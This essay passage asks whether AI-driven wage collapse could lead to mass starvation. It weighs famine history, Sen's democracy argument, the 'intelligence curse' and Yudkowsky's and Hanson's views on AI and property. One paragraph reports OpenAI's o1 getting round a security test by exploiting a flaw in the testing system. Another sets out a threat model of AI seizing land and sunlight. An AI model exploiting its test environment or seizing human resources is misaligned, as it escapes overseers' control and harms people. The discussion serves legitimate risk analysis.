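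Droughts ruined harvests across large parts of India in 1876, 1896 and 1899. Mike Davis, in *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), collects estimates that add up to between 12 and 29 million deaths in the famines that followed. He blames the British authorities for collecting taxes from starving farmers, giving very little relief and letting merchants export grain. India sent a record of about 325,000 tonnes of wheat to Europe in 1877–78, during a famine. By the World Bank's figure for what a person needs to survive, that would have fed about 1.3 million people for a year. The wheat could have saved many lives, but the drought affected tens of millions of people, so exports alone don't explain the disaster.

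Historians disagree about whether trade did more harm than good. Laxman Satya's *Cotton and Famine in Berar* (1997) argues that growing cotton for export left people in Berar more exposed to famine. Michelle McAlpin's *Subject to Famine* (1983) argues that railways made people in western India safer because traders could bring in grain when the local harvest failed. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found in 2010 that a lack of rain killed far fewer people in districts that the railway had reached. Smith is right that markets can move food away from hungry people, but they can also bring it to them if somebody is willing to pay.

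In the 1870s, the government of British India showed that it could prevent mass starvation, then decided that doing so cost too much. When the rains failed in Bihar in 1873, the official in charge of relief, Richard Temple, imported about 450,000 tons of rice from Burma, and very few people died. Critics attacked him for spending too much. Four years later, the government sent him to southern India with orders to save money, and he cut the ration for men on relief works to about a pound of grain a day, plus a small cash payment. Millions died in that famine.

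### Voters, journalists and armies

Sen famously claimed that no famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy. Rulers rarely go hungry themselves, so they need another reason to act. Elections give them one, and a free press makes famine hard to hide. China had neither when between 15 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961. India has had no famine on anything like that scale since independence in 1947.

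During a drought in the early 1970s, the Indian state of Maharashtra employed nearly five million people at the peak to build roads and dig reservoirs, mainly so that they could buy food. A government that wanted to support people after full automation could do the same, or give them money without requiring work.

Critics of Sen's claim point to smaller disasters in democracies. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated that the Maharashtra drought still caused about 130,000 extra deaths. The political scientist Olivier Rubin (2009) studied food crises in Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, and found that electoral politics sometimes pushed governments to help and sometimes hindered relief. Sen's defenders can reply that these weren't real famines or that the democracies weren't functioning properly, but the more often they do so, the less useful the claim is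 for predicting the future.

Democracies are also much worse at dealing with hunger that never becomes a sudden crisis. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had. If AI lowered wages gradually over decades, there might never be a single disaster that journalists could report and voters could punish the government for.

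The researcher Alex de Waal argues in *Mass Starvation* (2017) that modern famines are mostly political acts. He estimates that great famines killed an average of more than 900,000 people a year between 1870 and 1970, but about 75,000 a year after 1980. With better transport, medicine and aid, drought and poverty alone rarely kill on this scale. Where people still starve in large numbers, an army or government is usually besieging them, destroying their crops or blocking aid. In 2024, international experts confirmed a famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan, where fighting had kept out food.

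If de Waal is right, a collapse in wages would be unlikely to cause mass starvation unless those in power wanted it or didn't care enough to stop it. Aid agencies can feed people who are merely poor. But they need governments and donors to pay for the food, and they have never had to support most of humanity at once.

### People who grow their own food

A family that can feed itself from its own land has what Sen calls "trade-independent security". It would starve only if it lost its crops or its land, and in the past such families have lost both.

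In Ireland, a potato disease destroyed the main food of the rural poor, and about a million people died between 1845 and 1852. In Ukraine in 1932 and 1933, Soviet officials confiscated grain from the peasants who had grown it, and in Kazakhstan they took the herders' animals. In Bengal, peasants often gave up their land to buy food during the famine. A survey by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and colleagues suggests that roughly a quarter of a million families lost all their rice fields, which left them as exposed to hunger as the labourers.

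Few farmers are completely self-sufficient. Many sell part of their harvest and buy food later in the year, and they need cash for fertiliser, medicine and taxes. If everyone nearby lost their wages, these farmers would lose customers, and some might have to sell their land to pay their debts. They would still be much safer than people in cities who have only their labour to sell.

### Governments that don't need workers

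Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people make money for them by working and paying taxes, and people can threaten their power by voting or rebelling. AGI would remove the first reason and could weaken the second. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would earn nothing extra by teaching children to read. It might also worry that a generous basic income would leave it behind rival countries that spent the money on more AI.

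*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that citizens would lose their bargaining power, but Drago and Laine add a comparison with countries that depend on oil or mineral income. The governments of such countries often treat their people badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

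Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each for decades. Child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway, where the rate was about 3 by 2010, keeps its oil money in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. If the government spent 3% of the fund each year, it would have about $9,000 per person.

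Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil in 1969. Oman's sultan faced a rebellion when he took power in 1970, and Eibl and Hertog think threats of this kind push autocrats to spend money on welfare. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang and his inner circle have kept most of the oil wealth. Drago and Laine think a strong democracy could escape the intelligence curse as Norway escaped the resource curse. But they expect autocrats to stop buying off their people once AI can spot a revolt early and armed drones can put it down.

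Norway's success is only partly reassuring because the country still needs its nurses, builders and soldiers. We can't tell from its example how a democracy would treat citizens whose work had no value. We can't learn much about mass starvation from Equatorial Guinea either, because its population has grown several times over since Obiang seized power in 1979. Many children have died because of his government's neglect, but most people have kept supporting themselves by farming, fishing and working for one another. The oil industry had little use for their fields, but a government that could rent those fields to AI companies might not let people keep using them.

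Bengal fits Drago and Laine's argument more closely. The colonial government took great care to feed the workers it needed for the war but was slow to help the labourers it didn't need.

Governments already support many people who don't work. If they did this mainly as an investment in future workers, they would favour children, who may work for decades, over pensioners, who mostly won't work again. But according to the International Labour Organization, about 80% of people above retirement age receive a pension, while only 28% of children receive any cash benefit. Pensioners can vote, and many paid contributions while they worked. People with severe disabilities have less political influence, and many have never had a paid job, yet 39% receive disability benefits.

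People who produce nothing can evidently keep receiving money because of votes, past promises and sympathy. But workers now pay for much of this support, and they know that they will grow old and might become disabled. The owners of an automated economy would have less reason to think they could end up in the same position as the people they supported.

A government can also kill people who depend on its support. Nazi officials called disabled people "useless eaters", and the regime murdered more than 200,000 of them, though it could easily have fed them. This was the deliberate policy of a dictatorship that had already silenced the courts, the press and the opposition.

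### Would machines respect property?

Someone without wages could live off a farm or an investment only as long as nobody took it away. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AI far more capable than people would take whatever it could use, unless it cared about us.

Yudkowsky accepts that comparative advantage can let a stronger party gain from trading with a weaker one. In his example, the country of Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns, but trading one for the other still saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five.

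This calculation compares trading with leaving each other alone, and leaves out conquest. Suppose Freedonia could save ten hours by seizing Sylvania's land and building its own factories there. It would then gain ten times as much from taking the land as from trading. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who arrived in the Americas faced a similar choice, and that the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

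Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that machines would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for us, it would give up the same fraction of its energy as the billionaire Bernard Arnault would give up of his $170 billion by handing you $77. Arnault could easily afford that, but he won't send you the money unless he wants to. Yudkowsky estimates that about 800 gigawatts would power every human body, so keeping people alive would take almost none of such an AI's energy, but the AI would still need a reason to do it.

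He expects AI to keep wanting more because companies train it to be persistent, which helps it solve hard problems. In a security test in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, launched a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. This shows that an AI can be resourceful in pursuing a task, but it is much weaker evidence that future AI would want all the sunlight.

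Robin Hanson expects laws to protect people even from AI that doesn't care about them. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog post from 2009, he argued that sharing laws with machines matters more than sharing values with them. If there were many separate AI systems, they would need to own things and make contracts with one another. An AI that helped seize people's property would weaken the laws protecting its own. Similarly, young workers could overpower pensioners and take their savings, but this would make everyone's savings less safe. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose by fighting people.

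This argument is plausible while AI systems are numerous, similar in strength and dependent on courts that people help to run. It becomes weaker if they can agree to protect one another's property but not ours. Governments have protected some people's property and not others'. Native American landholdings in the United States fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million by 1934, while other Americans could rely on the law to protect their farms. Much of this loss was legal, under a federal law that broke up tribal land and opened some of it to settlers.

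Yudkowsky thinks people would die because AI was indifferent to them, not because of the labour market. They could all still have well-paid jobs when AI took their land.

### From mass death to extinction

Even the worst famines have left most people alive. The figures in the table are estimates, and historians dispute several of them, especially the one for Bengal in 1769–70.

| Famine | Deaths | Share of population |
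|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 1943–44 | 2–3 million | 3–5% |
| China, 1959–61 | 15–45 million | 2–7% |
| Ireland, 1845–52 | About 1 million | About 12% |
| Ukraine, 1932–33 | 3.5–4 million | About 12% |
| Kazakhstan, 1930–33 | About 1.5 million | About 25% |
| Bengal, 1769–70 | Up to 10 million | Up to a third |

If a famine killed a third of the people in the world today, about 5.5 billion would survive. It would take about 40 such famines, with no population growth between them, to reduce humanity to a thousand people.

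Competition from AI workers could stop wages from recovering after a famine, as Barnett argues. But the survivors could still farm the land the dead left behind, unless the machines or their owners took it first.

For everyone to die, governments and charities would have to fail in every country, including those where voters still held power. People who grew their own food would have to lose their land or their harvests. The owners of the machines would have to die too, although they would be richer than anyone in history. That could happen if they lost control of the machines, or if the machines made the Earth uninhabitable, as Critch and Krueger fear.

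For starvation to cause human extinction, it would also have to kill people who take no part in the world economy. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, live by hunting, fishing and gathering, and drive away almost everyone who tries to land. They earn no wages and buy no food, so they would starve only if someone took the island from them or something destroyed their food sources.
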